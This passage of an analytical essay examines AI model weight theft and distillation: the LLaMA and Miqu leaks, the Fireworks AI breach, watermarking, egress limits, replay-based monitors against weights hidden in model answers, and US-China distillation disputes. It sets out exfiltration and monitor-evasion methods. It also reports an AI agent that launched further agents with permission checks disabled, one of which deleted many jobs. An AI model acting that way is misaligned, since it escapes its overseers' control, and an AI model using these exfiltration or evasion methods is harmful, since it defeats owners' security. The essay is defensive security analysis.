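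A government needs no such justification for unfriendly acts that are lawful anyway, such as refusing visas or prosecuting foreign hackers in its own courts. To charge the five Chinese officers in 2014, the United States had to persuade a grand jury that they had probably broken American law. It did not have to prove to an international tribunal that China had broken international law, which would have been far harder.

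## Leaked model weights, from LLaMA to Fireworks AI

Restitution depends on the wrongdoer being able to return what was taken. Owners have lost control of model weights several times since 2023, and in the best-known cases no owner has said it recovered the copies. Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral spread on public websites, where anyone could see that they had leaked. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, took a month to report that intruders had reached its customers' weights.

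### LLaMA, copied within a week

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Researchers had to apply for a copy, and the licence prohibited commercial use. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download files through a torrent also pass pieces of them to others, so there is no central server to switch off. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* noted that Meta had begun taking requests only a week earlier. Fortune (2023) quoted the news site Vice, which called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model.

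Meta learned of the theft early because the copy was openly advertised, but the warning was of little use because anyone who had downloaded the weights could pass them on. The largest model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading the weights. GitHub took down 403 repositories, the original and other users' copies of it, because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed as much as the original did. The takedown made LLaMA a little harder to find, but the torrent and the copies people had already downloaded remained. The notice's legal basis was also uncertain, since no court had decided whether copyright protects numbers that a computer sets during training.

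By then outsiders already had much of the benefit. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. Three days later Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the same model. They had spent less than $600 training it to follow instructions. At the end of March a group from several American universities announced Vicuna, a chatbot built on a larger LLaMA model. Its developers published only the differences between their weights and LLaMA's, to respect Meta's licence. The differences were useless alone, but anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could add them to its weights to get Vicuna.

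Some of this work could have been done without the leak, since Meta was already giving university researchers access. The leak let people Meta had not approved do this work too, and it left Meta no way to withdraw permission from anyone.

Meta lost less than this suggests. According to Fortune, it said it would keep its open research practices. In May 2023, a Google engineer argued in a leaked internal memo that Meta was the clear winner because outsiders were improving its model for free. In July, Meta released a better model, Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially at no charge. But Meta was not selling access to LLaMA, and a company that depends on such sales could have lost a great deal from the same leak.

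### Miqu, which Mistral left online

On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only as an online service. Three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. He said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. He did not say when the employee had taken the copy, so the three days cover only the time between the public upload and Mistral's confirmation.

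The leak required no hacking because Mistral had given the customer the file. A pledge between governments would not have covered the leak unless a government had prompted the employee to do it.

Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the files. Mensch left a comment on the page suggesting that the uploader consider giving credit. Mistral had little reason to press the matter, since it announced a stronger model, Mistral Large, four weeks later. The uploader had released only compressed versions, with each weight rounded to save space. Nobody outside Mistral could undo the rounding, but the model was still good enough to build on, and users converted the files into a form they could train further and combined the result with other models.

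Both leaks support the view that an owner cannot recover weights once they are public. They are weaker evidence about how much harm follows, because Meta and Mistral both had better models within months and neither treated the leaked model as a state secret.

### Fireworks AI and the month it took to learn what was lost

Fireworks AI runs open models for more than 10,000 customers and lets them train their own versions. In October 2026 intruders got into its systems twice. Most of the account below comes from the summary of the company's two bulletins in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026).

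On 6 October Fireworks found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials, the keys and passwords that its own systems use. It began notifying customers the next day, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). In its first bulletin, on 9 October, Fireworks disclosed that the intruder had reached keys and tokens that some customers had stored for testing models. It said there was no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

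A company that rented machines to Fireworks for research and development was then itself attacked on 23 October. The next day the intruder used that company to reach Fireworks's development machines and ran an unauthorised program on them. Fireworks detected this the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

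By the second bulletin, on 9 November, Fireworks had hired investigators from the security firm Palo Alto Networks. They found that the intruder had reached billing records and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights.

| Date (2026) | What Fireworks or its customers learned |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Somebody is misusing internal credentials |
| 9 October | Some customers' stored keys are exposed; no evidence of access to models or datasets |
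| 24 October | An intruder has reached development machines through a cloud provider |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion, a customer, that intruders accessed a small set of data, which turns out to be test data |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders may have accessed customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms to Notion which data was affected |
| 9 November | Fireworks reports that intruders also reached datasets and incomplete weights in some accounts |

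Customers therefore learned that the weights were exposed 34 days after Fireworks detected the first intrusion. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which carried the Bloomberg story, attributes the exposure of models to the early October breach. If that is right, the intruder may already have reached the weights when the first bulletin went out. The bulletin was accurate about the evidence Fireworks had, but customers could easily have taken it as reassurance about the models.

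The same thing happened on a smaller scale to Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that Notion disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November and deleted everything it had stored there the next day. At the time, Notion still believed that only test data was involved. When it analysed the dataset that Fireworks identified on 8 November, it found transcripts of its users' conversations with Notion's AI. Deleting the data protected it from later intruders but could not affect any copy already taken.

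Some of the delay is inherent in such investigations. Investigators can see fairly quickly that a credential has been misused, but they then have to work out which files it was used to open, whose they were, and whether the intruder copied them or merely could have. For a pledge between states, a violation therefore has at least two detection times, one for the break-in and one for the loss. If a government protests as soon as it detects the break-in, it cannot yet say what was stolen, but waiting to confirm the loss may take weeks.

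Even in November, the published accounts did not say whose models the weights belonged to, or how many models there were. "Incomplete" could mean that part of each file was missing or that the customer had not finished training. Part of a file does not work as a model, but a half-trained model runs, and a thief with enough chips could finish training it. A partial file might also be more useful than usual at a company like Fireworks, where customers often adapt open models. If the stolen part held the customer's changes, the thief could download the rest of the open model.

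### What the intruders took and what customers could cancel

The Fireworks intruders also took credentials, and a customer can cancel a stolen key. The thief's copy then stops working, so early detection can deny the thief the benefit, as Nitze required, although in practice detection often came too late even for keys.

Uber had given a vendor access to a cloud environment holding drivers' licence data. According to Uber, an attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read that data on 7 October, one day after Fireworks began containing the breach. Uber's alerts did not fire. The vendor told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection.

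Cursor, which makes a code editor, had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. An attacker obtained the key, found other credentials in the records and used them to get into some of Cursor's internal services. On 29 October, 23 days after Fireworks first noticed something wrong, the attacker placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). At most 5,000 users received it. Cursor then deactivated the key and replaced the exposed credentials. The reach of the stolen data became clear only after this attack on Cursor's users.

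Fireworks linked the breaches to a financially motivated criminal group. Such groups resell access to AI models that someone else pays to run. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Such criminals probably want keys more than weights, because weights cost money to run, but they could still sell stolen weights.

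### Proving whose model it is

Mensch said the leaked copy of Miqu carried a watermark but did not say whether it had led Mistral to the customer. A forensic watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that encodes a message, which anyone who knows where to look can read. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a mark survives further training.

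Their message was 128 bits long, enough to record when a copy was made and which data centre or server held it. They added error-correcting bits, so that a reader could recover the message even if some bits came out wrong, and spread the result over randomly chosen weights in one layer of the model. The size of the change to each weight was

$$\gamma = \frac{6\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, a measure of how much they vary, and R is the number of weights that carry the mark. With 10,000 weights, each moves by 6 per cent of the standard deviation; with a million, by 0.6 per cent. Nobody could spot the mark in a single weight. An owner who knows the pattern can add up the small shifts across all the chosen weights, where the ordinary variation mostly cancels and the message does not.

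To protect the mark, Brown and colleagues estimated the direction in which further training would push the layer's weights, and chose a pattern that did not lie along it. They then trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens (word fragments). Fewer than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong afterwards, and error correction recovered the whole message. Making the mark took a tenth of a second on one chip, so an owner could give every server or customer a differently marked copy. If Mistral had done that, the mark in a copy found online would have identified the customer who received it.

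The experiment was a mild test. Brown and colleagues did not deliberately try to remove the watermark, as a capable thief would. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a thief who heavily compresses the weights before sending them out, then repairs the damage with 50 million to a billion tokens of further training. That is at least forty times as much training as they used to test the watermark, and their test involved no compression.

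Even a mark that nobody could remove would have limits as evidence. Someone has to read it from the weights, and a thief who runs the model on its own servers never shows them to anyone. The owner could compare the two models' answers, as Miqu's users did, but distillation can also produce similar answers. The mark also shows only where the stolen copy came from, not who took it or on whose orders.

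Trust is also a problem, because only the owner knows the secret pattern. An accuser with enough freedom to choose the pattern afterwards could find weights in any file that seem to contain almost any message. To produce the "authoritative and impartial" evidence that Iklé asked for, the owner would have to deposit the pattern with a neutral body before any theft. The mark could then settle whose model it was, and a compensation claim could move on to the amount, but the copy would keep running in the meantime.

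### Why a state thief would behave differently

The person who leaked LLaMA made it available to everyone, including Meta's competitors and any government that wanted it. A state that steals a model, by contrast, has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. Secrecy helps it avoid retaliation and steal the next model the same way, while the victim keeps planning as though it still had a lead. The Soviet Union likewise concealed its theft of atomic bomb secrets.

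A public leak permanently ends the owner's exclusive control of a model and lets anyone train away its safeguards. But the owner usually finds out within days, and outside researchers can examine the same weights. If the model is good at finding software flaws, defenders can also use it to find and fix them before attackers exploit them. A secret theft may leave the owner's sales unaffected for months while a single rival gains a military or intelligence advantage, and the people at risk do not know that they need to prepare.

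Detection is more useful against a thief who keeps the theft secret, because the thief gains partly from the victim not knowing. A state that has stolen a model still has it after being exposed, but the victim's government can now assume its rival has the model and speed up work on its defences or its next model.

A state that wants to hide a stolen model cannot let hundreds of companies sell products built on it, because each additional user makes a leak more likely. A real chance of detection could therefore deny the state part of the commercial benefit, even if nobody ever recovers the file. This is a narrow exception to the claim that verification cannot prevent anything once the copy is out. An intelligence agency that wants the model for hacking or code-breaking needs few users and loses little by keeping it secret. A state might also hide the model's origin by training it further and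 releasing it under a new name, in which case the owner's best evidence would be a watermark that survived the training.

A public leak can also help a state hide its own theft. A pledge that bans only theft would let a government download and use a model that someone else had leaked, so a government that stole a model could publish it anonymously and claim that it had downloaded its own copy. It would give up its exclusive advantage over other countries but would still have ended the owner's. A ban on keeping or running stolen models would close part of this gap if it covered copies that a state had downloaded or bought from criminals, but it would be hard to enforce once the model had spread widely.

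The known cases are also a biased sample. The LLaMA and Miqu copies became known because somebody published them, and Fireworks learned of its intruders because they misused credentials. A state that copied a model and kept it on a closed network would do neither, so the lack of a publicly confirmed case is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

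## Stopping a copy while it is being made

Detection can still prevent a theft while the copy is incomplete, so the owner's chances depend on how long the copying takes.

### How long a terabyte takes

If S is the size of the weights and R is the rate at which the thief can send data out, copying takes

$$T_{\text{copy}} = \frac{S}{R}$$

The thief gains nothing until the copy is complete, so the time to benefit is at least S/R, the time needed to copy the weights. Detection is in time if the owner notices the transfer and stops it before it finishes.

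Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte" in a February 2026 risk report. One terabyte is a million megabytes, and larger models take proportionally longer to copy. The last column assumes the owner needs 90 minutes to stop a transfer after noticing it.

| Usable outgoing rate | Time to copy one terabyte | Latest useful alarm, counted from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | About 1.3 hours |
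| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | About 11.5 days |
| 1 megabyte a second, cut 200-fold by checks | 6.3 years | Just short of 6.3 years |

The 90-minute figure comes from a real incident that did not involve the theft of weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's unreleased models. One of those models was reachable for roughly two weeks, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of a company document. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

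If a theft of weights went unnoticed for two weeks, the owner would be far too late to stop the copy at 100 megabytes a second and more than two days too late at 1 megabyte a second. An automatic alarm on outgoing traffic could react much sooner, perhaps within minutes. To stay safe even if the alarm fails, the owner can use the formula to calculate how low the transfer rate must be. For one terabyte of weights, with two weeks to detect the theft and 90 minutes to respond, the limit is about 0.8 megabytes a second.

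That cap has to cover everything leaving the system, because a thief may control many machines at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If the weights total one terabyte, each server sends 100 megabytes, which takes 100 seconds at 1 megabyte a second. Advances in model compression also shorten the copying time.

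Cutting the connection does not recover the part of the weights the intruder has already copied. If the intruder remains in the system, the copying can resume, so the owner also has to find and remove the intruder.

### Limits on what may leave

An egress limit applies this arithmetic by capping how fast data can leave. Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits around the systems that hold its weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as one of more than 100 new controls. Most of the others followed established practice at security-conscious companies, but Anthropic considered this one more experimental. Weights are large enough that limiting the rate can slow their theft, though it does little to protect something as small as a password.

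The system can block a transfer when it detects unusual outgoing traffic. To set limits on outgoing traffic, Anthropic's staff also had to work out how data was leaving their systems. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before detection would be "very difficult", even for an attacker who otherwise had deep access to its systems. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

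In April 2026, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its newest model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that contain weights.

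An egress limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage device, which could easily hold a terabyte. Anthropic addresses this risk with two-party control. Anyone who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

Outsiders cannot judge how well these measures work. Anthropic describes its egress limits without giving the rate. Its August 2026 risk report lists them among ten main controls, but the public version redacts caveats on six of the ten and does not identify which six. The report also describes a monitoring gap directly relevant to theft. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging ran an AI agent on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large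 number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had vanished, whereas a copied file would not have gone missing.

### Which attackers the laboratories can stop

The field usually rates protection against weight theft using the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Rinberg and colleagues summarise each level by the attacker it would probably defeat.

| Level | Attacker that the defences would probably defeat |
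|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

A pledge between the United States and China concerns levels 4 and 5, because it is meant to stop the two countries' own intelligence services from stealing weights. In a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, the director of the non-profit Palisade Research guessed that most laboratories were between levels 2 and 3. The director, who had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, thought the leading companies needed level 5 and cited a RAND estimate that the research for it might take five years.

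Two and a half years later the laboratories had still not reached that standard. Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They do not cover states that use previously unknown flaws, or insiders who have standing access to the weights. In August 2026 Anthropic stated that no developer of the most advanced models, including itself, could meet the bar against such attackers. Anthropic may not know its competitors' defences well, but it had no reason to understate its own. Its protections seem roughly equivalent to level 3, except that they do not cover the best-placed insiders.

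Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security close to level 4 for the whole industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams, but the company did not promise to meet that recommendation on its own. It also expects the problem to get harder, because stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive as developers make it harder to obtain a model's abilities through distillation and other means.

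### Checking the answers a model sends

A company that sells access to a model cannot block all outgoing traffic from the servers that run it, because it has to send customers their answers. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day. That averages nearly 12 megabytes a second, about 14 times the cap of 0.8 megabytes a second worked out above. An intruder who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, and an egress limit high enough for the service would let a one-terabyte model out in about a day.

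The defence relies on an honest server having little freedom in what it writes. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the server records the seed, a separate trusted computer can replay the calculation and determine which token the server should have chosen. The two do not always agree, because chips add numbers in varying orders, which slightly changes the rounding. In the study's experiments, this noise left more than one plausible token at only about 2 per cent of positions.

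Rinberg and colleagues model the problem as a game. The adversary has complete control of the server and receives a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights. It writes an answer and sends it to an accomplice outside. A warden, who knows the seed, inspects the answer and may flag it. The adversary wins if the warden lets the answer through and the accomplice reconstructs the whole string. A warden is secure if it rarely flags honest answers and the adversary wins hardly more often than by guessing, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

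The game gives a limit that holds however clever the adversary is. Where the warden would accept only one token, the adversary has no choice and can send nothing. Where it would accept two, the choice can carry one bit. If A_t is the set of tokens that the warden would accept at position t, the most an answer can hide is

$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \ \text{bits}$$

If two tokens are acceptable at 2 per cent of positions and only one elsewhere, an attacker can send an average of 0.02 bits per token. A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so sending it would take about 400 trillion tokens. Rinberg and colleagues treat the 2 per cent as a simplification and leave open how much larger it might be for prompts an attacker chooses.

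They tested the method on four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, or weights. Each model answered 500 prompts from real conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. For the largest model, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to under 0.5 per cent, while wrongly flagging about one honest token in 10,000. That slows the theft at least 200-fold, so with a terabyte of traffic a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

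The check also takes fairly little compute, because replaying a finished answer takes one pass through the model instead of one for every token, and the verifier needs to replay only a random sample. At an average of two kilobytes a message, a terabyte a day is 500 million messages. If 1 per cent of them carried stolen data, rechecking one message in 5,000 would catch about 1,000 a day.

The guarantee depends on a long list of assumptions:

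- The server has no way out except through its answers, so the thief cannot signal through timing or power use, and cannot carry off the hardware.
- The trusted computer that does the checking is honest and uncompromised.
- The log of prompts, answers and seeds is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- Nobody can predict or influence which messages the verifier will replay.
- Every outgoing message corresponds to a real incoming one.

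The adversary may control everything else, including the customers' prompts and every word the server sends. The second assumption is the hardest to guarantee, since an intruder who took over the main servers might also reach the verifier, which holds its own copy of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the verifier almost entirely offline, or running it on code from before the break-in. They add that the scheme cannot protect weights alone, and that the owner must still decide how to handle a suspicious answer, such as by withholding it and generating another.

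They also left open how to combine many small suspicions into one alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, turned the 2025 classification into an alarm that sounded at the first token it rated dangerous. It went off on nearly every 250-answer stream of normal traffic. If one honest token in 10,000 were flagged, 250 answers of 300 tokens each would produce seven or eight false alarms, and a security team would soon ignore the alarm. It also missed the simpler of two simulated attacks.

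The replacement monitor keeps a running score that starts at one. The score rises when an answer differs from the replay more than normal traffic would, and otherwise stays the same or falls. The alarm sounds at 200. On honest traffic the score does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitor runs. After allowing for errors in measuring normal traffic, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 per cent. This limit no longer holds if the model, the software or the mix of prompts changes, and the operator then has to measure normal traffic again.

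The new monitor caught the simpler attack every time, typically after 6 to 14 answers, when at most a few hundred bytes could have leaked. Against an attacker who knew more about the server's random choices, the results varied by model, and the monitor missed some slow leaks for all 250 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues concluded that these leaks might be too slow to steal a whole model but could still expose small secrets such as keys.

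A quick alarm shortens the time to detect, while the cap on hidden information lengthens the time to benefit even if no alarm sounds. A thief who has to wait 200 days for a complete copy may get a model that its developer has already replaced. Limiting centrifuges in the Iran nuclear deal gained time in a similar way, although the cap doesn't require the thief's agreement.

### Whose detection it is

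These alarms all go off inside a private company, whose staff can cut a connection within minutes without anyone's permission. Their government learns of the attempt if the company reports it, and the other government's promise does not affect how fast any of this happens. Governments took years to respond to Russia's missile and Iran's enrichment, so a defence that waited for them would fail even at the slowest rates a company could realistically impose on its customers.

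A pledge could still make an interrupted theft more useful as evidence. The victim's government could complain while the model was safe, with less pressure to retaliate than after a loss. The pledge would have to forbid attempts explicitly, because the 2015 agreement left it unclear whether a break-in violated it if the hackers took nothing. An attempt is as hard to attribute as a theft, since an alarm on outgoing traffic shows that data is leaving but not who is receiving it.

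Anthropic's policy suggests a larger role for agreements. It recommends that developers defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a "credible" shared safety regime. Under the policy, members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. That could save a lot of money, but the regime would have to be credible first, and the evidence for that would come largely from the owners' own alarms. An owner who relaxed its egress limits because a rival had signed a pledge would lose the best means of finding out whether the rival was keeping the pledge. DeSutter made the same complaint about arms-control treaties that persuade a government to neglect its other defences.

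The pledge would do more if the parties helped secure each other's models, for example by passing on warnings of attacks by criminals. Both governments have some reason to do this, since neither gains if a criminal gang steals the other's most dangerous model. But their intelligence services may be relying on the same software flaws as the criminals to spy on other targets, and might prefer to keep those flaws secret.

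### Keeping weights inside monitored data centres

Some proposals for AI treaties would go further and put the data centres that hold the weights under international monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. The aim is to check how countries use their deployed models, which is possible only if inspectors know where every copy is running. Preventing theft is a means to that aim, but such a treaty would still give both governments a reason to care whether the other's models were secure.

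Scher and Thiergart also describe a physical limit that inspectors could check without seeing any code. A group of, for example, 128 chips would have fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else, just fast enough for text. They proposed it to keep scattered chips from joining a large training run, and thought it needed only minor changes to existing technology. It would also work as an egress limit. But a connection that can carry answers to customers can also carry data hidden in those answers, so the owner would still have to check them.

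Monitoring creates new chances to steal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes network taps, devices vetted by both sides that would intercept data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator had declared. It also proposes analysing the data in small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. One country's secrets would then be processed in a place that the other country's staff had helped to build and guard. Scher and Thiergart call for data centres that every party trusts not to leak, and concede that this is "a tall order". Such a regime can start only after its members have largely solved the problem of theft, and Scher and Thiergart list securing weights among the work that has to begin early. They also note that if the United States kept its lead through export controls and very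 strong security around its weights, it might not need an international agreement, at least in the short term.

Baker and colleagues' regime may also be too slow to stop a theft. They designed it to find violations that use thousands of chips for months, whereas a theft may use one connection for an afternoon. Governments could set up three of its six layers of verification fairly soon (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence gathering), but these would rarely produce a warning within 2.8 hours. Two others, network taps and security features built into chips, might be fast enough, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers make substantial progress.

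## The dispute over distilling American models

Egress limits and checks on answers keep a model's weights inside its owner's systems. Distillation bypasses both because it requires only the model's answers. In 2026 American officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and the Chinese government threatened to retaliate if the United States acted on the accusation.

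### Copying a model by questioning it

In distillation, a developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and adjusts the weights of another, the student, until it gives similar answers. The teacher can also grade answers, and the developer can use those grades to train the student. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Anthropic's model, Claude, grade answers against a scoring guide.

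Answers are most valuable for distillation when they include the reasoning, because the student model then learns the method as well as the result. Advanced models work through a problem in many steps before they reply, but their developers often hide those steps from customers. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

Distillation is not unusual in itself. Google makes its small, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models in their research. Toner (2026) gave the Senate Judiciary Committee these examples and called distillation "not inherently nefarious". Anthropic objected to the lack of permission. It does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the laboratories bought access from resellers that ran thousands of fraudulent accounts.

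Distillation also runs to a different timetable from the theft of weights. Part of a weights file does not work as a model, but a distiller with half of the answers can train on that half. If it collects r answers a day, the number it holds when the owner finally shuts it out is

$$N = r\,(T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{respond}})$$

Stopping a distiller a day sooner therefore denies it something, although early answers probably teach the student more than later ones, so stopping halfway probably denies it less than half of the benefit. Unlike the victim of a copied file, the owner can also record what the distiller took and refuse its next request, because the owner's servers produce every answer. The copy is also worse than the original. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, conceded that models distilled this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according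 to Asia Times.

### Alibaba and 28.8 million exchanges

In a letter of 10 June 2026 to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Alibaba is a Chinese e-commerce and technology company whose laboratory makes the Qwen models. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported Anthropic's figures for Reuters. Between 22 April and 5 June, operators linked to Alibaba and its laboratory had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The three laboratories that Anthropic had accused in February had about 16 million exchanges in total, with more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

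Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, but only about 26 a day for each account. A busy programmer could easily match that, so an owner who examined accounts one at a time would have seen little to worry about. Anthropic instead looks for patterns across accounts, such as hundreds of them sending variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times. Such a pattern takes time to build up, and the distiller keeps whatever it collects in the meantime.

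Egress limits would not have helped. At two kilobytes an exchange, the whole campaign drew about 15 kilobytes a second, roughly a fiftieth of the 0.8 megabytes a second calculated earlier as a safe cap for a one-terabyte model. Answers ten times as long would still have stayed under the cap. Replaying the answers on a trusted computer would not have detected anything wrong either, because the model really did produce every answer.

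Freifeld's account of the letter doesn't say when Anthropic detected the campaign. Anthropic must have known by 10 June, 49 days after the campaign began and five days after the last exchange it counted. If it found out only when the traffic ended, Alibaba had already obtained everything it wanted. If Anthropic blocked the last accounts on 5 June, its response cut the campaign short, but there is no way to tell by how much.

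Alibaba may also have begun long before April. American agencies later accused it of distilling Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 in late 2025, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic did not name Alibaba in February. Either it had noticed the earlier distillation and kept quiet, or it had not yet noticed, and the distillation went undetected for about two months or more.

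Alibaba can still use whatever it had collected by June, and a Qwen model already trained on that data would keep what it had learned. How much any Qwen model gained is unknown. Anthropic told the senators that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Anthropic's advanced Mythos Preview model sooner, but this was a forecast rather than a measurement.

Anthropic did better against MiniMax, detecting that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But early detection did not end the campaign at once. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Banning accounts is slow because the resellers replace them. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers. MiniMax's haste suggests that answers from an older model lose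 their value quickly, which would limit the harm from a past campaign if the owner can protect its next model.

### What Beijing and the companies replied

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, by the next day. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who argued that the whole industry uses distillation to compress models and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. None of the six companies named in the American agencies' September accusations responded to requests for comment.

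Chinese officials responded on their behalf. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September, embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the agencies' charges as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

These replies do not address Anthropic's evidence. The company said it had traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, shared payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same operators on their own services. But Anthropic published a summary rather than the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. The accusers' position is also awkward, since CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that American AI companies face lawsuits from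 artists, authors and news organisations for training on their work without permission.

### Retaliation, security and diplomacy

The two governments' main steps in 2026 fall roughly into three kinds.

| Date (2026) | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Kratsios accuses Chinese entities and offers to help American companies defend themselves | Security |
| June | Trump orders officials to work with companies on protecting models | Security |
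| June | The administration holds back a trade blacklisting of DeepSeek | Diplomacy |
| 8 September | Three American agencies name six Chinese companies | Security |
| September | China warns of countermeasures | Threat of retaliation |
| 26 September | Both governments announce an AI incident channel | Diplomacy |
| 19 October | The United States sanctions five Chinese entities over secrets stolen from Google | Retaliation |
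| 19 October | The United States publishes an order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Security, on its stated ground |
| 21 October | China promises "all necessary measures" | Threat of retaliation |

Washington has punished very little distillation. The sanctions of 19 October concerned the theft of files by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Police arrested him in March 2024 and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant stakes or bonds in a company Ding founded and four investment entities. They came three and a half years after he finished copying.

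The order against DeepSeek is based on the risk that sensitive data might reach China, although it looks like retaliation. It requires 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) gives the order's original date as 24 July, almost three months before publication. No agency had disclosed using DeepSeek, as ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) notes, so the company probably lost few sales.

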